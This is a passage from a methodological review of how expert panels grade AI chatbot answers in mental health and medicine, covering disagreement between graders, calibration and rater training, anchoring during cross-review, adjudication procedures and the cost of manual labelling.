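Adding experts wouldn't help either, according to the study's first author, Kiana Jafari, who says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) that it makes no difference whether there are 3, 10 or 1,000. The team polled more than 100 audience members at a psychiatry conference, and they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll is weak evidence because it was informal and the audience was attending a talk about disagreement,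 but it makes it less likely that the three psychiatrists were unusual in disagreeing.

Her claim is partly right. With 42 psychiatrists, the average score for boundaries would be reliable, because a second panel of 42 psychiatrists would produce nearly the same average. But it would measure only the average opinion of psychiatrists. If half of them think like A and half like C, the average would fall halfway between two standards and give no reason to prefer either.

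Even a company that keeps every expert's label must eventually choose a rule for combining them, because it has to decide whether its chatbot should send a given reply to a suicidal user and whether to release the model. Suppose three psychiatrists rate a reply's safety as 5, 4 and 2, where 5 is safest, and the company requires at least a 4. The reply passes by majority, but it fails if the company averages the scores, which gives 3.67, or lets any one psychiatrist veto it.

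Majority and veto rules make different mistakes. Suppose each of three graders independently flags 70% of dangerous replies and 10% of safe ones. A majority rule then catches 78% of dangerous replies and blocks 3% of safe ones. A veto, which lets any one grader block a reply, catches 97% and blocks 27%. For a crisis line, the veto could be worth the extra safe replies it blocks. For a general chatbot, it might cut off many people who had no other source of help, a harm that Jafari and colleagues also worry about. Psychiatrists can estimate these harms, but weighing them is not purely a psychiatric question.

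Some disagreements should not be recorded as differences in perspective. If two physicians disagree about whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, one of them is wrong, and recording both views as equally valid would be dangerous. The case for preserving disagreement is strongest when graders agree on what an answer contains but differ on whether it is acceptable. Most studies, including this one, do not separate disagreements about content from disagreements about acceptability.

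The proposed remedies also have limits. Raters' declared outlooks are useful only if they predict scores, and the psychiatrist who put safety first wasn't the strictest on harm. Sending contested answers to a human works if a system can recognise them in advance, but attempts to do so on HealthBench did little better than chance. Sorting by topic is possible, but the difference between topics was small.

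An easier compromise is to store both the individual labels and the final decision. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents behave in risky situations, does this. Three people labelled each item, and the final labels are kept in a separate record, so the original labels stay unchanged. Of 243 items, 165 were unanimous, 67 had a majority and 11 remained tied. Anyone who prefers a veto to a majority can apply one to the original labels. Bentley and colleagues used the majority label as their reference, with a psychologist's rating deciding the single three-way split, and they reported how many ratings were split. Publishing the rule and the splits lets readers see whose judgement decided the label, though it doesn't make the rule right.

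### When patients' families grade the same text

All of these graders were professionals or trained annotators, and the text's eventual readers may judge it differently. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write plain-language summaries of the notes of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit. Two paediatric cardiologists from a pool of eight and two parents of heart patients from a pool of ten graded each summary on 4-point scales. None of the parents had a medical background.

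Parents rated the summaries' helpfulness between 3.25 and 3.36, depending on the question. The cardiologists rated it 2.97, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). Parents found some summaries very helpful that the cardiologists thought were of little help. Raters within each group agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the parents and 0.69 for the cardiologists), so a panel from one group alone would have given little indication that the other group disagreed.

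The gap of about 0.3 points between the parents' and cardiologists' ratings is uncertain. Parents rated how well a summary helped them understand, while cardiologists had to guess how helpful it would be to a family. The parents were also reading about other people's children, and some of them came from an advocacy group. The statistical test didn't account for each person grading several summaries.

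There seems to be little reason to treat the cardiologists' guess about what helps families as correct and the parents' own answer as wrong. The same argument doesn't extend to accuracy. The cardiologists rated the summaries 3.04 out of 4 for completeness, and a parent who finds a summary clear and reassuring may have no way of noticing what it left out.

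## Writing the rubric together and practising on it

The three psychiatrists had a calibration session and still disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer should matter. Panels can try to settle such questions before grading starts by writing or revising the criteria together, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. If this works, any later disagreements will be about the answers rather than the instructions.

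### From draft criteria to final grades

Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, a study of advice about nerve pain caused by diabetes. Five public chatbots each answered 60 patient questions. Four doctors and a nurse, all working in pain medicine, graded the 300 answers.

Two of the researchers drafted the criteria by listing six elements that a good answer to each question should contain, based mainly on clinical guidelines. Some elements were specific to the question, and others came up repeatedly, such as explaining when to see a professional.

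They then defined anchor points, which are descriptions of what each score means. An element scored 2 if the answer covered it fully, 1 if it was mentioned vaguely or incompletely, and 0 if it was left out or contradicted. Graders could call an answer unsafe only if they could identify a plausible way for it to cause harm, so an overconfident tone was not enough by itself. Advice to soak numb feet in warm water qualified because a person who can't feel heat may not notice a burn.

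The researchers fixed these elements on 17 July 2026, the day before formal grading began, so that nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the scores. But the same two researchers had run and checked a readability analysis of the answers on 15 and 16 July, so they could have tailored the standard to those answers.

The graders practised on 25 answers to five extra questions. Each grader scored all 25 alone before the group met to discuss the differences, because talking first would have hidden where they read the rubric differently. The discussion focused on distinctions that are easy to get wrong, such as whether an answer that leaves something out is merely incomplete or unsafe.

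Gu and colleagues then discarded the practice scores. Graders who have just discussed an answer tend to agree on it even if they haven't learned a rule they can apply to others, so only new answers can test the training. The graders submitted their labels for the 300 new answers before any further discussion. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.874 for safety. On the other three measures, the intraclass correlations for a single grader ranged from 0.874 to 0.881, far above the psychiatrists' 0.27.

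The practice session, the narrow elements and the graders' shared specialty may each have helped. Every grader practised, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from the other two.

Gu and colleagues' graders did not write their own rubric. Clinicians had a larger part in writing *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to simulated teenagers in distress. They described what a chatbot should and should not do in 72 scenarios. The researchers condensed these descriptions into criteria, and the group refined them over 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring. The final rubric has 22 criteria.

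People who help write a criterion know what it was meant to cover, which should make it easier for them to apply. Their agreement may therefore overstate how well outsiders would apply the written rubric alone.

### Expert review without practice

Having experts approve the criteria is not enough. *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (Park, Abbasian and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 100 mental health questions. Mental health experts had reviewed the questions and model answers and validated the framework, which included five safety criteria scored from 1 to 10. The only anchors were "lowest" and "highest", and the paper describes no practice round.

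Their paper is inconsistent about how many experts graded the answers. It gives the number as five in some places and three in others, and the table of results has three columns:

| Criterion | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows practice guidelines | 8.1 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| Identifies and manages health risks | 8.0 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Responds consistently in critical situations | 7.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
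| Provides resources | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Empowers users to manage their health | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

The three experts graded the same answers, yet their averages for critical situations ranged from 1.6 to 7.2. General severity can't explain this, because Expert 3 was the most generous on practice guidelines. Park and colleagues say the experts interpreted the criteria differently.

The wording of the criterion seems to have left room for experts to score the same answer differently. It covers whether the chatbot consistently recommends immediate medical help when a user has symptoms of a life-threatening condition, but the experts applied it to all 100 answers, including those about insomnia, low self-esteem and burnout. One expert might give an answer about insomnia a high score because it didn't need to recommend emergency care, while another might give it a 1 because it didn't recommend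 any. Both could defend their score. Scoring a few practice answers would probably have exposed the problem.

The ambiguity affected the study's conclusions. Park and colleagues based their concern about chatbots in a crisis partly on the average of 4.6 for critical situations. Without Expert 3, that average would have been 6.1.

Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which criteria applied to which questions. Their criterion about warning signs that need urgent care applied to 50 of the 60 questions, and graders skipped it for the other ten.

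### How well calibrated panels agreed

VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Its developers first had 15 clinicians with limited training use an early version of the rubric. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The developers blamed the limited training and unclear distinctions between the rating options.

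For the next round, Bentley and colleagues trained and calibrated the six clinicians whose alpha was 0.77, gave them the 30-item form, and checked their agreement after every 30 conversations. The published counts imply that two clinicians now gave different ratings 17% of the time (229 of 1,350 pairs).

Training may well explain part of this large improvement. But the developers had also rewritten the rubric, introduced the detailed form, and used different clinicians and conversations, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

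The effect of the check-ins is also unclear. Agreement fell slightly despite the feedback, with an alpha of 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Bentley and colleagues note that it might have fallen further without the feedback. Each batch came from a different chatbot, so the later conversations may have been harder to grade.

Even these clinicians sometimes gave opposite ratings. Their most common disagreement, in 63 of the 229 pairs, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which have a milder category between them. This is partly because the scoring rule lets one serious fault determine the rating. If two clinicians both admire a supportive conversation but only one notices that the chatbot never gave a valid 24-hour crisis line, their ratings will be at opposite ends of the scale.

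Agreement was lower in SAFE-Teen, with an alpha of 0.55 among the three clinicians who rated each conversation. They worked independently and decided, for each criterion, whether it applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met it, partly met it or missed it. Ten clinicians took part in all, over two calibration rounds covering 30 conversations.

This figure comes from the calibration rounds themselves, so it doesn't measure agreement after training. It pools ratings from the first and second rounds, so it can't show whether the clinicians improved. It also mostly reflects agreement about whether a criterion applied, since most of the labels were "does not apply".

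Mock and colleagues report that the sessions reduced the clinicians' disagreements but did not end them. The clinicians had trouble telling "partly met" from "missed". They also differed over how actively a chatbot should ask about risk when asking might introduce a worry the teenager hadn't raised. A clearer definition could fix the first problem. Settling how actively to ask means choosing between two possible harms, and someone has to make that choice before a rubric can include it.

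| Study | Preparation | Agreement between single graders |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | fixed rubric; 25 practice answers | kappa 0.87; ICC 0.87–0.88 |
| Bentley and colleagues | training, calibration and check-ins | alpha 0.77 |
| Mock and colleagues | 11 rounds of rubric work; two calibration rounds | alpha 0.55, during calibration |
| Jafari and colleagues | 90-minute session | ICC 0.27 |
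| Park and colleagues | expert review of the framework | no coefficient; averages from 1.6 to 7.2 on one criterion |

The table can't be used to rank training methods, because the panels judged different things on different scales and the researchers used different statistics. None of these studies had a comparison group that used the same rubric without practising.

### Controlled tests from medical education

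Researchers at medical schools have trained some examiners and not others, then compared their scores. These examiners watch students examine a patient or stitch a wound and score them against a rubric.

Researchers divide rater training into four types. Rater error training warns graders about habits such as leniency and the halo effect. Behavioural observation training teaches them to record what they see before judging it. Performance dimension training explains what each criterion covers. Frame-of-reference training gives graders a shared idea of what each score looks like, usually by having them score examples and compare the results. This last type is the closest to a calibration session.

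Evidence from other fields suggests that rater training helps. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt of 29 comparative studies, in which all four types of training had moderate benefits. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most.

In medicine, the results are much weaker. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies that trained physicians to assess trainees and had some form of comparison. Ten found no effect, two found an improvement in the quality of written reports about trainees, and only two found better agreement or accuracy. In one of those last two, Holmboe and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to a four-day workshop, and those who were assigned to it still showed better agreement eight months later.

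Many of the studies that found no clear benefit were small and could have missed a real one. For example, Robertson and colleagues randomly assigned 47 surgeons to watch a training video or not. Agreement was slightly better among the trained surgeons, but chance could explain the difference.

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 studies, includes a newer trial by Yeates and colleagues with 171 examiners from 12 medical schools. The trained group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, learning what scores experts had given and why, and discussing them. Both groups then scored two new performances. Training did not improve accuracy overall, measured as closeness to the intended score, and a small sample is less likely to explain the result in this trial.

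It did improve accuracy on the borderline performance, and it brought examiners with unusual scores closer to the rest. These were secondary results, so they need repeating, but they make sense because most examiners can recognise an excellent student without help. Similarly, practice may help little with chatbot answers that are plainly good or bad, and more with those near a pass mark.

Training can also make graders stricter without making them more accurate. In a 2014 study by Weitz and colleagues, 21 physicians, some of whom had attended a 90-minute calibration session four days earlier, scored videos of medical students. The trained physicians gave lower marks but came no closer to an expert panel's scores. Someone comparing a chatbot's grades from a trained panel with older grades from an untrained one could mistake stricter grading for a decline in the chatbot's quality.

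Longer sessions have not reliably worked better. Newble and colleagues found in 1980 that two and a half hours of training improved agreement no more than half an hour of training or no training, though they waited two months before testing. Watari and colleagues found in 2023 that two 90-minute online discussions improved physiotherapists' accuracy compared with a control group, and accuracy was still higher a month later. Physiotherapists who had been accurate from the start did not improve.

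Studies without a control group can report far larger effects. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training. Graders whose agreement starts near zero have a lot of room to improve, and training may help most when a rubric is new and confusing. But some of the gain may come from using the rubric more. In one study that Thampy and colleagues review, examiners became more accurate when they saw the same scenario again.

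These results apply only roughly to chatbot grading. Examiners often score a performance as it happens, while graders of text can reread both the answer and the rubric. Rereading could make a calibration session more useful, because graders can check each rule as they apply it, or it could make the session less necessary. A trial that randomly assigned half a panel to practise before grading chatbot answers would settle the question, and it would cost little more than an ordinary evaluation.

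### Agreeing on the wrong reading

Even if practice makes graders agree more, their labels may be no less biased. Through discussion, graders settle on one reading of the rubric, and their labels become more accurate only if that reading is right.

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are unsafe. Two graders each flag 14 of the unsafe answers and 8 of the 80 safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on about 77 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.34. Then they hold a calibration session and decide that leaving out a warning sign makes an answer incomplete but not unsafe. Afterwards, both flag the same 10 unsafe answers and the same 8 safe ones.

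Kappa has risen to 1, but each grader now misses ten unsafe answers instead of six. Before the session, at least one grader flagged about 18 of the 20 unsafe answers, so following up on every disagreement would have found most of them. Now the graders agree on every answer, so following up on disagreements can't find the ten they both miss.

Gu and colleagues' graders practised distinguishing incomplete answers from unsafe ones. Their rule is reasonable, and with it they rated 28 of 300 answers unsafe. A stricter rule, applied just as consistently, would have led to a higher count.

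Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, directly tested the link between agreement and accuracy. Five language models acted as judges, scoring items using rubrics split into small clauses. Han and Kim found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most and had another model rewrite them more clearly. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other clauses. They then compared the judges' scores with existing human labels, which had not been used in the rewriting.

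On a set of news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised the judges' alpha from 0.577 to 0.646. The control edits had almost no effect, so the improvement came from targeting the disputed clauses. But the judges' scores did not move closer to those of human experts. The correlation between them changed by −0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

The other two datasets provide less evidence. On HealthBench, the edits didn't detectably change the judges' agreement with each other or with physicians, but the edits covered only 5 of 34 criteria and 15% of the test items. On a set of written conversations, agreement among the judges rose by 0.027, below the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance, and their agreement with people barely changed.

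Their explanation is that the model rewriting a clause had information showing that the judges had read it differently, but not which reading the human experts had used. It could therefore make the clause clear but give it the wrong meaning.

Doctors in a calibration session have more information to draw on. They can look up a guideline, explain what happened to a patient, or ask the person who wrote the criterion what it was for. Discussion may therefore improve accuracy as well as agreement when a disagreement has a factual answer, so Han and Kim's null result may not hold for expert panels. When the dispute is about values or style, a guideline may not help, and the group may adopt the view of its most senior or most confident member. Training can also change scores without improving them, as it did in Weitz and colleagues' study, where physicians became stricter but no more accurate.

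A panel can check whether practice reduces bias by including answers with known faults in the set it grades afterwards. Researchers could add a dangerous drug combination to one answer and pad a copy of another. Graders who had practised should catch the error more often, and reward the padding less, than graders who hadn't. If they only give more similar scores, the session has improved their agreement without reducing their bias.

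## Reviewing each other's labels

Even graders who have practised together will misread some answers. Many teams therefore add cross-review, in which graders check each other's labels, and adjudication, which settles the disagreements that remain. Teams use these terms for four quite different procedures.

Suppose a physician passes the invented warfarin answer because they overlooked the effect of regular paracetamol. A second physician could label the answer without seeing the first label, or review that label and confirm or change it. The two could also discuss the answer until they agree, or a third expert could decide.

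| Procedure | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to leave | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second label | oversights by one grader | errors that both graders make | keeps two separate opinions |
| Review of a visible label | obvious slips | wrong labels that look plausible | the reviewer may anchor on the first label |
| Discussion to consensus | misreadings, and facts that only one grader knows | shared errors | turns several opinions into one, possibly the senior grader's |
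| Ruling by a third expert | errors in the answers that reach the expert | errors in all other answers | depends on what the expert sees before ruling |

An independent second label shows where two people disagree, but someone still has to work out who is right. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection of ER, PR and Ki-67 in breast cancer*, a Chinese study of tumour tests, single readings matched the reference score 80.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for readings that included a second opinion. But on one item, 83% of single readings and 46% of readings with a second opinion were wrong.

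Discussion can fix a mistake when one grader knows something the other doesn't, but it can be hard to tell afterwards whether it did. In *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers checked a model judge's verdicts on 150 chatbot replies to people caring for relatives, many of whom had dementia. They first checked 50 replies each on their own, then reviewed all 150 together. They accepted 137 verdicts when working alone and 133 after discussion, so the discussion changed at least four labels. It is unknown whether those changes were corrections. It is also unknown how often the three would have disagreed, because each reply had only one label before the discussion.

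### Anchoring and deference

A reviewer who sees the first label may stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in pathology, described in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022). Specialists each examined 18 skin biopsies, then examined them again more than a year later with another pathologist's diagnosis attached. The trial included 149 pathologists and 5,322 readings, according to the medical news site Healio (2022).

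The attached diagnosis pulled the specialists' own diagnoses towards it, whether it was more or less severe, and led some of them to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Ordinary inconsistency could change a diagnosis between two readings, but it wouldn't keep moving diagnoses towards the attached one. Most of the specialists preferred to see an earlier diagnosis, and those who had said such information did not influence them at all were influenced in a similar way. Elmore and colleagues recommend hiding the first opinion from anyone who is supposed to give an independent second one.

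The attached diagnosis came from an experienced, certified colleague, so we can't tell from the trial whether pathologists stuck to it because they saw it first (anchoring) or because they reasonably trusted an expert (deference). To test this, researchers could attach the same diagnosis to the same slide and attribute it to a senior specialist for half the readers and a trainee for the rest. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians relied about equally on advice from an AI and from a radiologist, which hints that the advice matters more than who gave it.

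Model judges also follow earlier labels. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 22% of the mistakes when it did not see the earlier label and 11% when it did.

The effort of correcting a label can also affect whether reviewers reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 members of the public to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

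Checking a colleague's medical judgement differs from checking an AI's figures, but many review forms create the same incentive. If approval takes one click and a correction requires a written reason, a tired physician has a motive to approve. A form that asks reviewers for their own label before showing the existing one removes that incentive and prevents the existing label from anchoring their judgement.

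Reviewers can also form opinions of the people they review. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time quickly form a view of its quality. Shuffling the labels and removing the names makes it harder to form such a view.

### Factual errors that first graders missed

Review can only fix mistakes that someone raises. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how many mistakes the first round of grading misses. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, including 140 from a model instructed to insert an error. They split each answer into sections at the line breaks.

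Twenty people then did the first round of grading, marking the sections where they found errors. Eight were medical professionals, six were students in medical training and six were AI researchers. The graders disagreed about 402 of the 1,741 sections that made a claim and had labels from several graders. They agreed about the other 1,339, marking an error in only six of them.

Cecil and Freedman next had GPT-5 look for errors. They sent 834 sections to adjudication, mainly the 402 disagreements and 389 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged. Two groups reviewed the sections separately. General practitioners used their own knowledge, and trained fact-checkers had to find published evidence.

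The practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. An original grader's label identified only 21% of the errors the practitioners found and 20% of those the fact-checkers found. Of the errors the practitioners found, the medical professionals among the original graders caught 12%, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The professionals may have caught fewer because they could rely on memory, while the students and researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer. The groups graded different sections, though, so the comparison is rough.

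Graders tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, two of them would together have caught 38% and seven about 80%. The initial graders together flagged at most 410 of the adjudicated sections, leaving at least 282 of the practitioners' 692 errors unflagged. A team that adjudicated only its graders' disagreements would have missed all of these.

The 21% is less reliable than it looks because the procedure biased practitioners towards finding errors. Before judging a section, they read on the form that some reviewers had noticed issues with it. They then found an error in 65% of cases. Next, they read the reviewers' comments. Only those who had found no error or were unsure had to judge again, this time assuming that the comments were correct, so this step could only raise the share of cases with an error. That share rose to 85%, and more than a third of the "no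 error" judgements changed.

The two rounds also used somewhat different standards. Graders in the first round did not have to verify references, while practitioners could count a nonexistent publication as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that practitioners ruled wrong had comments about citations.

Even so, the practitioners called 35% of sections seriously wrong before reading any comments, and the fact-checkers, who had to look for their own evidence, had nearly the same catch rate. The original graders clearly missed a lot, though how much is uncertain.

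The adjudicators' rulings are not fully reliable either. Two practitioners both ruled on 114 of the sections and agreed on 81% of them. This is close to chance, because they found errors in about 89% of cases, and two people who did so at random would agree 80% of the time. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections. Contested sections are harder than average, so these figures probably understate agreement on ordinary ones.

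More than 900 sections never reached an adjudicator, because nobody had flagged them or, in a few cases, everyone had. Some of the unflagged sections probably contain errors. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, it flagged sections it had passed the first time. They did not adjudicate a random sample of the unflagged sections, which would have shown roughly how many errors remained.

Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on another group's labels. In *MedExpert*, Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues had clinical experts annotate 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Cecil and Freedman took 124 sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with those experts. Of the 65 that only GPT-5 had flagged, adjudicators found errors in 51, or 78%. The errors ranged from a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis to a claim that could do real harm, about how much bleeding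 is normal afterwards.

In the other 59 sections, the original experts had marked an error and GPT-5 had not. The adjudicators upheld only 32 of those labels. Either the experts raised many false alarms or the adjudicators defined errors differently. Cecil and Freedman used a broader definition than the original project and warn against treating their results as an audit of that project.

### When one expert's label decides

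Some teams let the more senior of two graders settle disagreements instead of using a third expert. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, did this while building a guardrail, a program that checks a mental health chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology independently labelled the same 94 user messages. They had agreed in advance to use the more experienced trainee's label wherever they differed.

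The two trainees agreed fully on 41 messages, used the rule for 52, and settled one in a meeting. So for more than half the messages, at least one reference label is a single person's opinion. The rule did not affect their labelling, since both had finished before it applied. When graders settle disagreements in a meeting instead, there is no record of a junior grader giving way.

The researchers kept the other trainee's labels, so they could test how much it mattered whose labels they used. They had compared the guardrail with a model judge that checked whether replies contained a crisis line when the message called for one, and they scored the same verdicts from that judge against each trainee's labels. By the senior trainee's labels, 13 replies lacked a crisis line they needed, and the judge missed 2 of them, or 15%. By the other trainee's labels, 18 replies lacked one, and the judge missed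 1, or 6%.

Both rates come from too few cases to conclude much about the judge. A 95% confidence interval for 2 in 13 runs from about 4% to 42%. Lyu and colleagues draw no conclusion from the shift. They report that no other measure moved by more than 6 percentage points and that none of their findings changed direction. But a developer who read only that the judge misses 15% of cases would not know that the rate was 6% under a colleague's equally careful labels.

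The trainees' disagreements also exposed a gap in the rules, which didn't cover whether self-injury without suicidal intent should trigger a crisis line. The senior trainee decided in writing that it should, and the team added this to the rules. A written decision applies to every later message, and other clinicians can read it and object. But the senior trainee alone settled all four questions that came up this way, and Lyu and colleagues caution against reading the rules as broad clinical agreement.

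### When reviewers approve nearly everything

Readers can easily mistake a high approval rate for independent agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their grading criteria for Japan, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers with Japanese ones. A language model drafted the changes and a specialist physician accepted or revised them. Two other physicians then reviewed the criteria without knowing who or what had written each one.

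Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria, yet their kappa was close to zero. Hisada and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of objections, which makes kappa unstable. At least one reviewer objected to 65 of the 1,020 criteria, but if any objection counts as a flag, the published agreement implies that both objected to the same criterion only about once. Two reviewers who each flagged 33 criteria at random would overlap about as often. This suggests that the reviewers were noticing different faults, so a third reviewer would probably have found more.

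The reviewers also graded a chatbot's answer to each conversation in the same session in which they revised the criteria. The grades therefore come from people who were still deciding what the criteria should require, rather than from a separate panel applying a finished rubric. The budget allowed each reviewer 15 minutes per conversation, or little more than a minute to review and apply each of about 13 criteria.

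The two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of those grades, with a kappa of 0.51, even though they had approved nearly all the criteria. Approving a criterion only requires finding it reasonable, and two physicians can do that while interpreting it differently.

The review was still worth doing. Without knowing which criteria were which, the physicians objected to 14.1% of those that came straight from machine translation and 5.0% of those the model had drafted. Quality control also found faults in the original HealthBench, including a criterion that deducted eight points for correct first aid.

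### When only the largest gaps get a ruling

Adjudicating every disagreement takes time, so some teams adjudicate only the biggest. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 30 patient cases in both Polish and English. Two physicians scored each of the 360 answers out of 24 points, and their scores differed on 125. A third physician ruled on the 18 with the largest gaps, which ranged from 3 to 8 points. The researchers averaged the two scores for the other 107.

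This shortcut probably mattered little for the study's main question. The physicians agreed closely before adjudication, with an intraclass correlation of 0.972. If the third physician's scores fell between the other two, the 18 rulings moved the overall average by at most 0.2 points, far less than the 6.7 points by which one model scored higher in English than in Polish.

The size of the gap between two physicians' scores is a poor guide to its importance, though. Deciding correctly whether a patient needed hospital care earned one point. Two physicians who disagreed only about that would have been one point apart, so their disagreement would never have gone to the third physician.

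The published figures suggest that the researchers dropped the two answers on hospital care that the physicians disagreed about. The physicians' kappa of 0.98 for that decision fits two disagreements in 360 answers. Two of the twelve accuracy rates for it, 93.1% and 75.9%, are impossible with 30 cases but match 27 of 29 and 22 of 29. Some of the accuracy rates for the final diagnosis follow the same pattern.

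Nobody rechecked the 235 answers on which the physicians' scores matched. Both physicians used the same scoring sheets, which listed the acceptable diagnoses for each case. If a sheet left out a reasonable diagnosis, both would wrongly mark it down. A lower cut-off for adjudication would not catch this error, because the two scores would be the same.

### A review procedure that the evidence supports

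None of these studies tested a complete review procedure, but together they support one with four steps.

1. Every grader labels alone and submits the labels before seeing anyone else's. The pathology trial is the main reason for this step, since specialists followed an earlier opinion even when they believed they didn't.
2. The team stores the original labels separately and never overwrites them. Lyu and colleagues could show how much one person's judgement mattered only because they had kept the other set.
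3. A further expert reviews the disagreements together with a random sample of the agreements. The two kinds come in shuffled order, without names or earlier labels, and the expert records a label before reading anyone's comments. Disagreements about safety go to the expert however few points they involve.
4. The team publishes the agreement between graders before review, the number of labels that review changed, and any result that depends on whose labels it uses.

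Teams skip the sample of agreements more often than any other step, and including it can change the result. Suppose two graders label 300 answers as safe or unsafe. They agree that 220 are safe and 20 are unsafe, and they disagree on 60. The expert confirms the 20 unsafe labels and finds 25 unsafe answers among the 60 disagreements, for a total of 45, or 15% of all answers.

The expert also checks a random 55 of the 220 answers that both graders passed and finds that 3 are unsafe. At that rate, about 12 of the 220 are unsafe, which raises the estimated share of unsafe answers in the whole set from 15% to 19%. The estimate is rough because 3 in 55 is compatible with about 4 to 33 unsafe answers among the 220. If that range is too wide for the decision, the expert can check more of the 220.

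The agreement figure has to come from before the review. In this example, the graders initially agreed on 80% of the answers, which helps a reader judge how clear the rubric was. Once they have discussed every difference or accepted a ruling on it, they agree on 100% of the answers, whatever the quality of their labels.

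## What manual labelling costs and how labels go missing

Practice rounds, second labels and decisions by another expert all take experts' time. Teams that don't have enough of it give some answers fewer labels or none, and other labels go missing unintentionally.

### The price of a thousand answers

The time a panel needs is roughly

hours = answers × graders × criteria × time per label

In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took an average of 239.3 seconds to grade a whole answer on three criteria, or about 80 seconds per label. At that pace, three physicians grading 1,000 answers would produce 9,000 labels in 199 hours. Grading six sentences per answer would take them 383 hours.

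Bologna and colleagues paid physicians $25 an hour, which is low for a doctor but in line with what the physicians asked for on a freelance platform. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, paid doctors $65 per session to judge exchanges between chatbots and simulated users with mental health problems. The median session lasted 22 minutes, so the pay was about $177 an hour.

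| 1,000 answers, three physicians | Hours | At $25 an hour | At $177 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 199 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Six sentences per answer | 383 | $9,600 | $68,000 |

A panel of confirmed psychiatrists could well cost more than even the higher rate. Of the 27 doctors, 17 did not disclose a specialty, and the other ten were general practitioners, non-specialists and one anaesthetist. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) used much cheaper labour, with six annotators who had mental health backgrounds. Four were unpaid, and the other two earned 20 yuan (about $3) an hour.

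Hourly pay also exaggerates the difference in price per label. The hourly rate in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study was seven times that in the cheaper study, but the price per item was only two and a half times as high. Their doctors took about 83 seconds to read one short exchange and give two ratings, so each exchange cost about $4.10 to grade, compared with $1.70 for a whole answer in the cheaper study.

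Adding criteria takes less time than the formula gives, because a grader reads the answer only once. If reading took 90 of the 239 seconds, each criterion took about 50 seconds. Going from three criteria to eight would then double the time per answer instead of multiplying it by 2.7. Adding graders brings no such saving, since every new grader has to read everything.

A team would save little money by skipping practice and review. Suppose the three physicians each score 25 practice answers and attend a 90-minute meeting, and a fourth later checks 250 of the 1,000 answers. That adds about 26 hours to the 199, or 13%.

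Graders also have to fit this work around other jobs. By the published averages, each of Bologna and colleagues' six physicians spent about 29 hours grading, 10 on whole answers and 19 on sentences. In a survey afterwards, they rated the effort at 4.0 out of 7 for whole answers and 4.8 for sentences. With only six people, one or two could account for that difference. The survey also can't show whether tired physicians graded worse.

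### Different ways to spend the same budget

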